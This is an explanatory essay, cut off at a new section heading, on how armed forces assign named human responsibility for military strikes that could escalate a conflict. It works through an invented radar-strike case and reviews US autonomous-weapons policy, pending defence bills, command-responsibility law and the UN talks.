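# Human chains of responsibility for military actions that could escalate a conflict

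## What a chain of responsibility is and why escalation makes it matter

A human chain of responsibility for a military action is the unbroken line of named people, each answerable for a stated part, from a state's political authority down to the person whose decision causes the action. The idea applies to any use of force but matters most for escalatory actions, which could lead another state to respond with more force, in more places, or with graver weapons. Armed forces have long used ranks, orders and signatures to tie such actions to particular people. This is harder with weapons that can pick their own targets and with software that recommends targets to people who have little time to check. Both technologies are spreading. The Pentagon wants a single four-star command for autonomous warfare to be in initial operation by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term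 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### The radar case

The radar case is an invented example in which two states are in a stand-off at sea, short of war. One of them has twelve armed uncrewed aircraft flying ahead of its ships, all under a single operator. The aircraft find that a radar on the other state's coast is tracking the ships. Software recommends a strike, and the chance to carry it out will pass in 90 seconds.

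The radar tracks ships and can help guide missiles onto them, so the recommendation is sensible on its face. The radar also supplies data to the network that would warn the other state's leaders of an incoming missile attack. Destroying it would make them less able to detect such an attack just when they are wondering what will happen next.

The technologies involved already exist. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in 2022 for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, describes a 2020 US military experiment, Project Convergence, that cut the time between detecting a threat and launching a response from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that the American defence company Anduril markets teams of drones under one human operator, and that the Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy radar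 emitters by the early 1990s.

### Who is responsible? Several questions in one

Suppose the strike goes ahead and the other state demands to know who is responsible. That question combines at least five separate ones, about authority, control, responsibility, accountability and traceability.

Authority is the right to order or permit an action. A person holds it by office or by delegation, in which someone senior passes on a limited part of their own authority and remains answerable for doing so. Control is the practical ability to make the action happen or to stop it. A person can easily have one without the other. Suppose the rules of engagement (the orders stating when, where and against whom a force may use weapons) allow only the admiral to authorize a strike on the mainland. If a message takes four minutes to reach the flagship and come back, the admiral has full authority over the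 radar strike but no control over it. The operator can launch the missile with one tap but has no authority to do so.

In the narrow sense used here, a person is responsible for a decision if some part of it was their own duty. For example, an intelligence officer might have been assigned to mark in the target database that a radar feeds the missile-warning network, and never done it. That officer could neither order nor stop the strike on the radar, but is still responsible for part of what went wrong. Accountability means having to answer afterwards to someone who can reward, correct or punish. A government can hold almost anyone accountable. It might dismiss a squadron commander who took over that morning and had no part in what happened, while the intelligence officer moves quietly to a new post.

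Traceability is the ability to reconstruct who did what and on what information. The aircraft's logs may record the recommendation, the tap and the launch to the millisecond, but if no officer has the duty to read the logs or the power to act on them, no one is held accountable, a gap that researchers have studied. Conversely, an admiral can publicly take full responsibility for a strike that no one can reconstruct.

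A chain of responsibility is an attempt to make one named person accountable for each action. That person should have had authority over the action, enough control for that authority to mean something, and a duty to make the judgement, and should have left evidence of making it.

A person can be accountable for a military action without being guilty of a crime. Jenks accepts that machines cannot take on legal obligations, so people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the law of armed conflict tolerates some harm for which no one is at fault, and investigations of combat incidents often fail to assign responsibility to anyone. Jenks reasonably asks why anyone should expect more once AI is involved. Part of the answer, for escalatory actions, is that the other government expects an account as well as the courts, and may expect one even when nobody has committed a crime. Command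 responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes they failed to prevent or punish, therefore covers only some of the actions for which someone must answer.

The current American definition of "chain of command" dates from June 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump defined it as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who direct, control and hold authority over others for a lawful purpose. Because the links are individuals, software cannot be one of them. The definition covers only authority over subordinates. Accountability to superiors appears in a separate paragraph, which holds commanders and agency heads to obligations on free speech, surveillance and privacy. The public text does not mention escalation.

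CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads the memorandum as placing accountability for AI inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. A Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* similarly said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. That rules out blaming the software but doesn't identify which person is responsible. In the radar case, the operator and the chain of command include everybody from the person at the screen to the president. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, S.4697, is more specific. It uses the term "designated commander" for the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain with command authority over a given autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. That would tie one officer to each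 system, but it would not identify one person responsible for each decision.

### How a conflict escalates

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) for the US Air Force after a 2004 war game in which uncontrolled escalation surprised both players and controllers. They define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, a single missile that kills nobody may cross a very important threshold even where a large increase in bombing would cross none. The threshold depends on the other side's judgement, so the attacker may not know where it is.

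Morgan and colleagues separate three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation:** a state crosses the threshold knowingly, as Germany did in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare.
- **Inadvertent escalation:** a state intends the act and fails to foresee how the other side will take it, as when UN forces drove into North Korea in 1950 and China entered the war.
- **Accidental escalation:** the act itself was a mistake, as when German bombers hit London in error on 24 August 1940 and Britain raided Berlin the next night.

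Accidental escalation also includes cases where forces act on purpose but against their leaders' wishes, because they misunderstood or ignored their orders.

The radar strike is deliberate if the political leadership knows about the missile-warning link and orders the strike anyway. It is inadvertent if the admiral approves it to protect the ships and has never heard of the link. It is accidental if the operator fires without permission, or if the missile was meant for something else. The damage looks the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Threats can deter a deliberate act but not an inadvertent one, because the people about to commit it do not realise that they face a choice. They need information. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and clear rules of engagement.

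The nearest real analysis to the invented radar case dates from the Cold War. Barry Posen, a political scientist whose work the RAND team retells, argued in the 1980s that in a conventional war in Europe, NATO would suppress Soviet air-defence radars and attack Soviet missile submarines as part of its military operations. With its early warning crippled and its retaliatory force shrinking, Moscow might fear that a nuclear first strike would soon be possible, and might use its own nuclear weapons before it lost them. Soviet leaders could hardly have warned NATO about this, because the warning would have revealed the weakness. The radar's owner has the same reason to keep quiet about the radar's second function. Johnson (2021) returns to this Cold War thinking in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* to ask whether AI-enabled capabilities raise the risk.

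On one reading of the record, provocative incidents rarely lead to war. According to an article from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, such incidents can escalate a crisis, but few wars have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a useful corrective to the idea that states drift into war unintentionally, but it is compatible with the danger in the radar case. Chinese leaders did authorise their country's entry into the Korean War, but Washington had failed to foresee that its own advance would lead them to do so.

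### How much the machine decides

In the radar case, the kind of weapon the aircraft are determines whether the operator makes the decision. The standard American categories come from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The categories depend on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that the operator can step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may handle the tracking, timing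 and homing itself. Academic writers often make roughly the same distinction by describing a human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" for supervised ones.

| Type of aircraft | The human's part in the radar strike |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator selects this radar; without that, nothing happens |
| Operator-supervised | The aircraft attack unless the operator stops them in time |
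| Autonomous, unsupervised | Someone launched the aircraft hours earlier to attack coastal radars, and no later human decision follows |

The Department of Defense adds that a "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla, and not a general class or model of equipment. This matters for the last row because an officer who sends the aircraft out against "coastal radars of this type" has not selected a target in the directive's sense. The weapon is therefore autonomous, however its maker describes it.

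Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how its operators are ordered to use it as well as on its engineering. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which by the company's account can run a whole mission with an operator only supervising. Yet according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. A standing order can therefore move a weapon from one category to the other without any change to the hardware, and a different order can presumably move it back. Anyone who names an accountable person for the semi-autonomous mode has to check whether that person should still be accountable when the mode changes.

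The software that recommended the strike is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Directive 3000.09 covers weapon systems and excludes systems that are not weapons, so on an ordinary reading it does not cover this software, even though the software may have done most of the choosing. *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the directive's test is about function, so software that selects targets and directs weapons onto them should count as a weapon system itself. The argument is strong for software that can complete the strike with no human step, but weaker for software that can only recommend, because a person still formally selects the target, even if 90 seconds leaves little time for a meaningful choice.

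Bondar and Mande also report that one small attack drone in Ukraine typically needs three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. The radar case has one person for twelve aircraft. In principle, that makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but it also leaves nobody nearby whose job is to disagree.

### Why a named person matters more here

Someone should be answerable for every strike. When a strike could escalate a conflict, that person and the state that appointed them face three further demands.

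Someone has to weigh the other side's reaction. In an ordinary strike, most of the judgments concern the target and its surroundings: whether it is military, who is near it, and what destroying it would achieve. In the radar case, the most important fact is what a government several hundred kilometres away will conclude. The safeguards in Directive 3000.09 mostly guard against the "unintended engagement", which the Department of Defense defines as force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. A missile that hits this radar and harms nobody nearby is an intended engagement and, by that measure, a success. Software that ranks targets by the threat they pose to ships will not account for the radar's link to missile warning unless someone has built that in. A person therefore needs to have the stated duty of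 asking about that link, and access to the intelligence needed to get an answer.

That person, or another one, must also be able to stop the act. Unlike an ordinary strike that goes wrong, an escalatory one may be the first of several exchanges, and the later ones may do most of the damage. If only one of the twelve aircraft has fired, a person who has the authority to recall the other eleven, a working link to them and a few minutes to act can still change what follows. The White House memorandum calls part of this "controllability", the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. But controllability is a property of equipment, and it helps only if a particular person is watching and knows that stopping the act is their job. Speed makes that job harder, since, as the RAND team points out, technology that lets a force fight faster also lets it cross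 thresholds faster.

After a military action that could escalate a conflict, the state must be able to say whether anyone ordered it. In the middle of a declared war, the enemy assumes that a strike was intended. In a crisis, what the other side ought to do next depends on who ordered the strike, if anyone did. A strike ordered from the capital is a policy, but if an officer exceeded orders, an apology and a court martial might settle the matter. Responsibility cannot always be established. At Lexington in 1775, neither the British nor the colonial commander ordered the first shot, and nobody knows who fired it. The fighting that followed lasted six and a half years, though the shot did not cause the American Revolutionary War.

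A government's claim that a strike was a mistake is weak evidence, because a government that had ordered the strike would say the same. Naming the person responsible and producing the orders and records gives the other side something to check, though this may not persuade it, and some governments would rather keep their actions deniable. An honest account can also cause alarm. If software recommended the strike and an operator with 90 seconds to decide agreed, the other government learns that the same thing could happen tomorrow and will ask who has the power to prevent it.

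## What law and policy already require

There are many rules on responsibility for military actions, but most of them don't establish who must answer for the radar strike. International criminal law punishes commanders for crimes their subordinates commit, but a strike on a military radar may not be a crime. American policy requires senior officials to approve certain weapons, but they may have approved these aircraft years before the strike, with quite different targets in mind.

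### Command responsibility

The laws of war have long required someone to be in charge. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, militia members counted as lawful fighters only if, among other conditions, they had a commander "responsible for his subordinates". Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be criminally liable for crimes committed by their subordinates. The doctrine's main treaty sources are the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions and the 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court.

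Article 87 of the Protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches of the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol by the people under their control, suppress any that occur and report them to the competent authorities. Commanders must also make sure their troops know the rules. Under Article 86, superiors face penal or disciplinary responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew, or had information that should have led them to conclude, that it was happening or about to happen, and did not take every feasible measure within their power to prevent or repress it.

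Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns this into a test for a criminal court, and a prosecutor has to prove every part of it. Forces under the commander must have committed a war crime or another offence within the court's jurisdiction, and the commander must have had effective control over those forces. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, so a formal title is neither necessary nor sufficient. This is control over people, which is easier to have than control over events. For example, the admiral whose messages take four minutes cannot stop the missile but can have the operator arrested.

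A prosecutor must prove that a military commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to commit them. For a civilian superior, such as a defence minister, the prosecutor must prove that he or she knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. Political leaders are therefore harder to convict than the officers below them.

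The superior must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities, and the crimes must have resulted from a failure to exercise proper control. This can be hard to prove. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, over murder, rape and pillage by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulties of commanding troops remotely in a foreign country. That reasoning may be relevant to people who supervise weapons from another continent.

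All of this applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, and in the radar case there may not be one. In an armed conflict, a radar that can guide missiles onto ships is an ordinary military objective. If no civilians are near it, destroying it breaks no targeting rule, even if the strike alarms the other government. Because the two states are not yet at war, the strike might violate the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and the Rome Statute includes a crime of aggression. But only people who can effectively control or direct a state's political or military action can commit that crime, which rules out the operator, and the act must be a manifest violation of the Charter. One missile fired at one radar might well not meet that standard.

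Suppose that one of the aircraft mistakes a lighthouse for the radar and kills the keeper's family. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the aircraft has neither. It also isn't a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility, because nobody can teach it its legal duties or put it on trial. A commander who launched the weapon knowing that it could not tell a lighthouse from a radar might be directly guilty for launching it. A commander who relied in good faith on proper testing probably committed no crime, which is why people speak of a responsibility gap.

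The United States, Russia and China are not parties to the Rome Statute. The United States has also not ratified Protocol I, though its law-of-war manual includes a form of command responsibility. Ordinary military discipline is a more realistic sanction for most escalatory actions than prosecution for war crimes. A court martial can try an officer for dereliction of duty, or for disobeying the rules of engagement, when no war crime has occurred. But a dereliction charge requires that someone had already assigned the officer that duty.

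State responsibility fills part of the gap without assigning responsibility to an individual. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces, even when a soldier has exceeded his authority or disobeyed orders. Article 91 of Protocol I likewise makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The radar's owner would have to show that the strike breached an international obligation, but not who tapped the screen. The remedy would be reparation from one state to another, which might be paid without any officer having to explain what happened.

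### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in November 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Emmons (2023) reported in *Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive* that the Pentagon also set up a working group on the subject at that time. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the new version, called it "not a major policy change" and told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

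The directive's central requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not clearly define "appropriate". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that the standard does not require manual control of the weapon. A person can meet it by assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. So the officer who sent out the aircraft hours ago against "coastal radars of this type" may have exercised all the judgment that the policy requires.

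The directive defines a class of weapons that need no operator once activated, and sets out how to get such weapons approved. A Defense Department official told NOTUS in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but that is wrong in the usual sense of the phrase.

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons required people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" them to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. In the radar case, that duty applies equally to the operator, the squadron commander, the admiral and perhaps a minister. The directive does not specify which of them is accountable if nobody took enough care.

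The directive is much more exact about who approves a weapon. According to Basumallik and colleagues, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the weapon is used in operations, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Under the 2012 text, reviewers had to confirm, among other things, that the weapon would finish an engagement in the time its commanders intended, or else stop or request further human input. These officials are identifiable, and their approvals presumably leave a record. But they approve a type of weapon, and one approval may cover thousands of uses over many years, so they will not have heard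 of the radar in this case.

Several kinds of weapon do not need the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, provided that an uncrewed aircraft carrying one will not start choosing its own targets when it loses contact with its operator. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt if they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks and do not select people as targets. The 2023 version extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An autonomous strike on the coastal radar would not qualify, because a radar that tracks ships is not an incoming attack.

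Autonomous weapons may also use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, without senior review. This exemption makes sense for protecting civilians but much less sense for preventing escalation, because a jammed radar, like a destroyed one, provides no missile warning.

Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09 exclude autonomous and semi-autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. If software broke into the radar's network and switched the radar off without human approval, the other state's leaders would face the same blank screen, but the directive would not apply. Other rules, many of them classified, govern military cyber operations, so the exclusion does not mean that nobody has to approve them.

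The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although the 2012 text still required the legal review. Congress has sought more information about this process. Basumallik and colleagues describe requirements in the annual defence laws for a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, yearly reports through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons approved and deployed, and, since the law for fiscal year 2026, written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must be unclassified and include the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. Congress would learn about policies and weapons from these disclosures, but not who approved a given strike.

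### NSPM-11 and the missing rewrite

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, so the Pentagon's 90-day deadline for updating the directive was 3 September. The missing update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without making it public. In the second case, the defence committees are entitled to their briefing and could learn of the update well before the public does.

The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version of the directive has to achieve. The White House wants the Pentagon to be deliberate about the AI it adopts, choose systems that fit within the existing chain of command, and review the directive every year. It also wants military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Much of the text on control concerns suppliers. No company may be able to disable a system that troops depend on, or to alter it materially without the government's approval.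 The public text doesn't define human judgment or specify who approves a strike. The memorandum also rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, which had told agencies to establish clear human accountability for high-impact AI decisions.

People who know the directive well disagree about how much to worry. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Reliability addresses only part of Gallego's fear, since a weapon that works perfectly can still hit the wrong country's radar at the wrong moment. Just Security argued in July for updating the definitions while keeping their basic structure. The Pentagon seems more worried about delay. In a January strategy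 memo that Basumallik and colleagues quote, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth judged the risks of moving too slowly to be greater than those of "imperfect alignment".

### The 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, which is one reason to want the rules in a statute. The *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, warned the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prohibit AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing a person without real human control. The obvious place for such rules is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill that Congress treats as must-pass.

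The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence authorization bill by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would also put the directive's review process into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

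The committee's text requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The phrase also appears in a separate bill from Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, and the committee drew on substantial portions of a Kelly proposal. Kelly's bill defines the phrase as the ability of a human commander or operator to understand the weapon's operational context, supervise it, step in or end its use of force, and ensure that it complies with the law. The definition does not require anyone to be held accountable. A well-trained operator with a working stop button would meet it even if, after a disaster, every officer in the chain blamed another.

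Kelly's bill also may not guarantee that a person can stop a weapon. Its design rules apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and the ones on supervision and termination apply only "when appropriate given system design". There are decent reasons for these qualifiers, since a weapon flying through heavy jamming may have no link to anyone, and a ban on such weapons would be a very different bill. Still, on a generous reading, a manufacturer could build a weapon that no one can recall and then argue that recall was not appropriate to its design.

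Kelly's provisions on records and incidents are stronger. Weapons would have to record operators' actions as well as the machine's, in enough detail for a later review. Reports to the repository would include cases in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. Operators could report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. The bill is modelled on aviation safety reporting, which suits near misses well. But its reporting categories cover malfunction, anomalous behaviour and loss of control, so a strike on a radar that went as planned and alarmed a nuclear power would not clearly fit any of them. The bill also defines force as kinetic, which excludes cyber attacks and jamming.

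Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee print from May 2026, would instead give the Secretary of Defense a year to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and related policies. The Secretary would have to include requirements for operator intervention, auditability, traceability and accountability, but the bill mostly specifies only that these be "appropriate" or "operationally responsive". Another section would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

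The House text is vague, but unlike the directive, it covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* also highlights this provision. The software that recommended the radar strike would plainly fall under it. Kelly's bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability", which probably includes the same software, though most of the bill's detailed rules seem designed for weapons.

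The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a compromise that negotiators had worked out between that bill and the Senate committee's. Negotiators routinely drop or rewrite provisions at this stage, so a human-oversight rule in the June bill may not be in the December version. Anyone relying on one of these provisions should check it against the December text. The compromise becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

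### Declarations, summits and the UN talks

In 2019 the countries in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must also ensure accountability by operating autonomous weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control". But the principles are not binding and do not describe what such a chain consists of.

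The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. States that endorse it agree to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train people to recognise automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

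The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have gradually lost the support of the largest powers. At The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China backed a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, under which humans stay responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI, but China did not endorse it. At A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not.

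Only the UN talks could lead fairly directly to a treaty. The group holding them works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a binding agreement by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft text. Two months later, a UN General Assembly committee voted 156 to 5 for a resolution urging the group to finish its work; the United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate ran until the Convention's review conference in November 2026. A new protocol enters into force six months after its twentieth ratification, so even one adopted at that conference would not bind any state before the middle of 2027.

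### Human judgment or human control?

A dispute over two phrases underlies much of the diplomacy on autonomous weapons. The United States favours "appropriate levels of human judgment". Many other governments, along with the ICRC and the Stop Killer Robots campaign, want some form of human control, often "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013.

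The advocacy group Article 36 says meaningful control involves predictable and reliable technology, users with accurate information about the weapon and where they are using it, the possibility of timely human intervention, and accountability. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter version in 2018. They said a system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. The second condition comes close to requiring a named individual, though that person might be a designer rather than an officer.

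In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the United States argued against measuring control. It proposed asking whether a machine helps carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and said that more autonomy can sometimes do this better. A missile that steers itself onto a chosen radar is under less manual control than an unguided bomb, but is much less likely to hit a nearby village. This is a good argument against defining control as manual operation, but a weaker one against defining it as the ability to intervene, because an intention can become outdated. The officer who launched an aircraft in the morning may have intended to hit coastal radars, and by the afternoon the two governments may be negotiating.

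For actions that could escalate a conflict, advocates of human control have the stronger argument on timing, because an aircraft that someone can still recall gives diplomats more time. But their rules also don't address how the other government might react. The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, keeping them away from civilians, and limiting how long and over what area they operate. An isolated coastal radar could meet all of these conditions, so someone would still have to ask what else the radar does.

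China supports human control in principle but defines the weapons it would ban very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to learn and evolve beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to count, the ban would cover almost nothing that a military would want to buy. China considers weapons that humans can suspend at any time "acceptable", however autonomous they are otherwise.

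Russia accepts that humans should stay in control but opposes any new binding treaty because it considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. It also insists that each state should choose its own methods of control, such as limits on a weapon's targets, duration or area of use. Its position is closer to the American one than its wording suggests, because both countries want the standard to vary with the weapon and the situation. The draft text in the UN talks uses a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

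### Who has to be named

Most of these texts assume that there is a responsible human somewhere without requiring anyone to say in advance who it is.

| Text | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|
| Protocol I, Articles 86 and 87; Rome Statute, Article 28 | Any superior who meets the tests, usually worked out after a crime |
| Rules on state responsibility | The state |
| Directive 3000.09 | Named offices that approve a weapon; nobody in particular for a strike |
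| NSPM-11 | Commanders and agency heads, for duties on speech, surveillance and privacy |
| Senate committee bill | Commanders and operators in general |
| House print, Section 1513 | Nobody; the Secretary would write rules on accountability |
| S.4697 | One "designated commander" for each weapon |
| UN guiding principles and Political Declaration | A responsible human chain of command, with no one singled out |

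Of the texts in the table, S.4697 comes closest to naming a responsible individual. The bill would tie one officer to each weapon, but it is only a proposal. Britain and Australia have their own schemes that name officers. Additional Protocol I puts some duties on the right people. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify the target and take precautions to spare civilians. In the radar case, though, the recommending software did much of the planning, and the operator had 90 seconds to decide. Article 57 does not require either the software or the operator to take into account whether the radar is also part of a missile-warning network, or to pass the decision to someone who would know.

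## Deciding which actions need a named person's approval

Current laws and policies give little guidance on which actions might widen a war and should therefore go to a senior person, so armed forces have to work that out for themselves. They usually use a list of reserved actions, which forces may take only with the approval of a named person at or above a set level. All other decisions stay with whoever would normally make them. The list has to cover the radar strike but stay short enough that the named person has time to read each request.

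A useful list of actions that need a named person's approval describes things that a staff officer or software can check, such as a type of target or a line on a map. An entry such as "anything that could escalate the conflict" would not work, because the operator would have to make the judgement that the list is supposed to leave to someone more senior.

### Five tests for an escalatory action

A planner can start with what the action would hit. Any list of targets that need a named person's approval should include nuclear forces, the sensors that warn of an attack on them, the satellites that carry their orders and the leaders who would give those orders. Posen argued during the Cold War that conventional attacks that threaten a state's nuclear forces could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Power grids, dams and chemical plants are less clear-cut, because their loss mostly threatens the population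 rather than the deterrent.

Governments publish some of what they are sensitive about. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in November 2024. *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), translated by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute, lists conditions for possible nuclear use, including a strike on vital sites whose disruption would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces. It separately lists "military dangers", which include damage to environmentally hazardous facilities and actions that isolate part of the country. Planners can copy such entries almost word for word, but the result may be incomplete, because the doctrine also makes it a principle to keep adversaries guessing about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response.

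Location is the easiest test to automate, since software can compare a target's coordinates with a map. In 2024, the United States barred Ukraine from firing American weapons into Russia, then made an exception for the area near Kharkiv, as the nuclear policy analyst James Acton explains in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (2024). Location rules flag targets even when nobody has noticed their importance. The radar strike would go to the admiral because the radar is on the mainland. But a map doesn't help with satellites, and it helps little with computer networks, where the machine that matters may be in a third country.

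Whether a strike needs a named person's approval depends partly on whom it could hit and which states could be held responsible. A missile that kills a third country's technicians may bring that country into the war. A state may also be held responsible for an ally's attack. Russia's doctrine, for example, treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack. A state that supplies missiles or target data therefore needs to include its partners' use of them in its list of actions that require approval. *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House allowed vetted American companies to launch cyberattacks on foreign criminal groups, but not on hackers directed by a state. This distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply. Some criminals work for a government part of the time,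 so a company could attack a foreign state by mistake.

Planners should also consider whether an action's effects are reversible. Jamming ends when the jammer is switched off, but a destroyed radar may take years to replace. This is a good reason to let a more junior officer approve jamming, but only if the other side can tell that the effect is temporary. Cyber operations are harder to judge because their effects can spread between connected systems. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* treats this spread as the key collateral damage risk of cyber operations.

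The last and hardest test is how the other side could misread the action. A rough check is to imagine the same thing happening at home. Acton urges American officials to consider how they and Congress would react if someone attacked an American early-warning radar. The check works badly when one side is much stronger. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) point out in *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* that Russia and China worry about losing their nuclear forces to an American first strike, while Washington has little such fear of them. An American officer could honestly say that an action wouldn't alarm the United States even though it would terrify Beijing. Someone who studies the other government professionally should therefore help write the list.

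An action that would damage nuclear forces or their warning systems should need approval at the highest level even if it passes every other test, so the tests can't simply be added up into a score. For most other targets, a reasonable scheme might require a regional commander's approval if one test raises concern and a minister's if several do.

### Entanglement, or one target with two jobs

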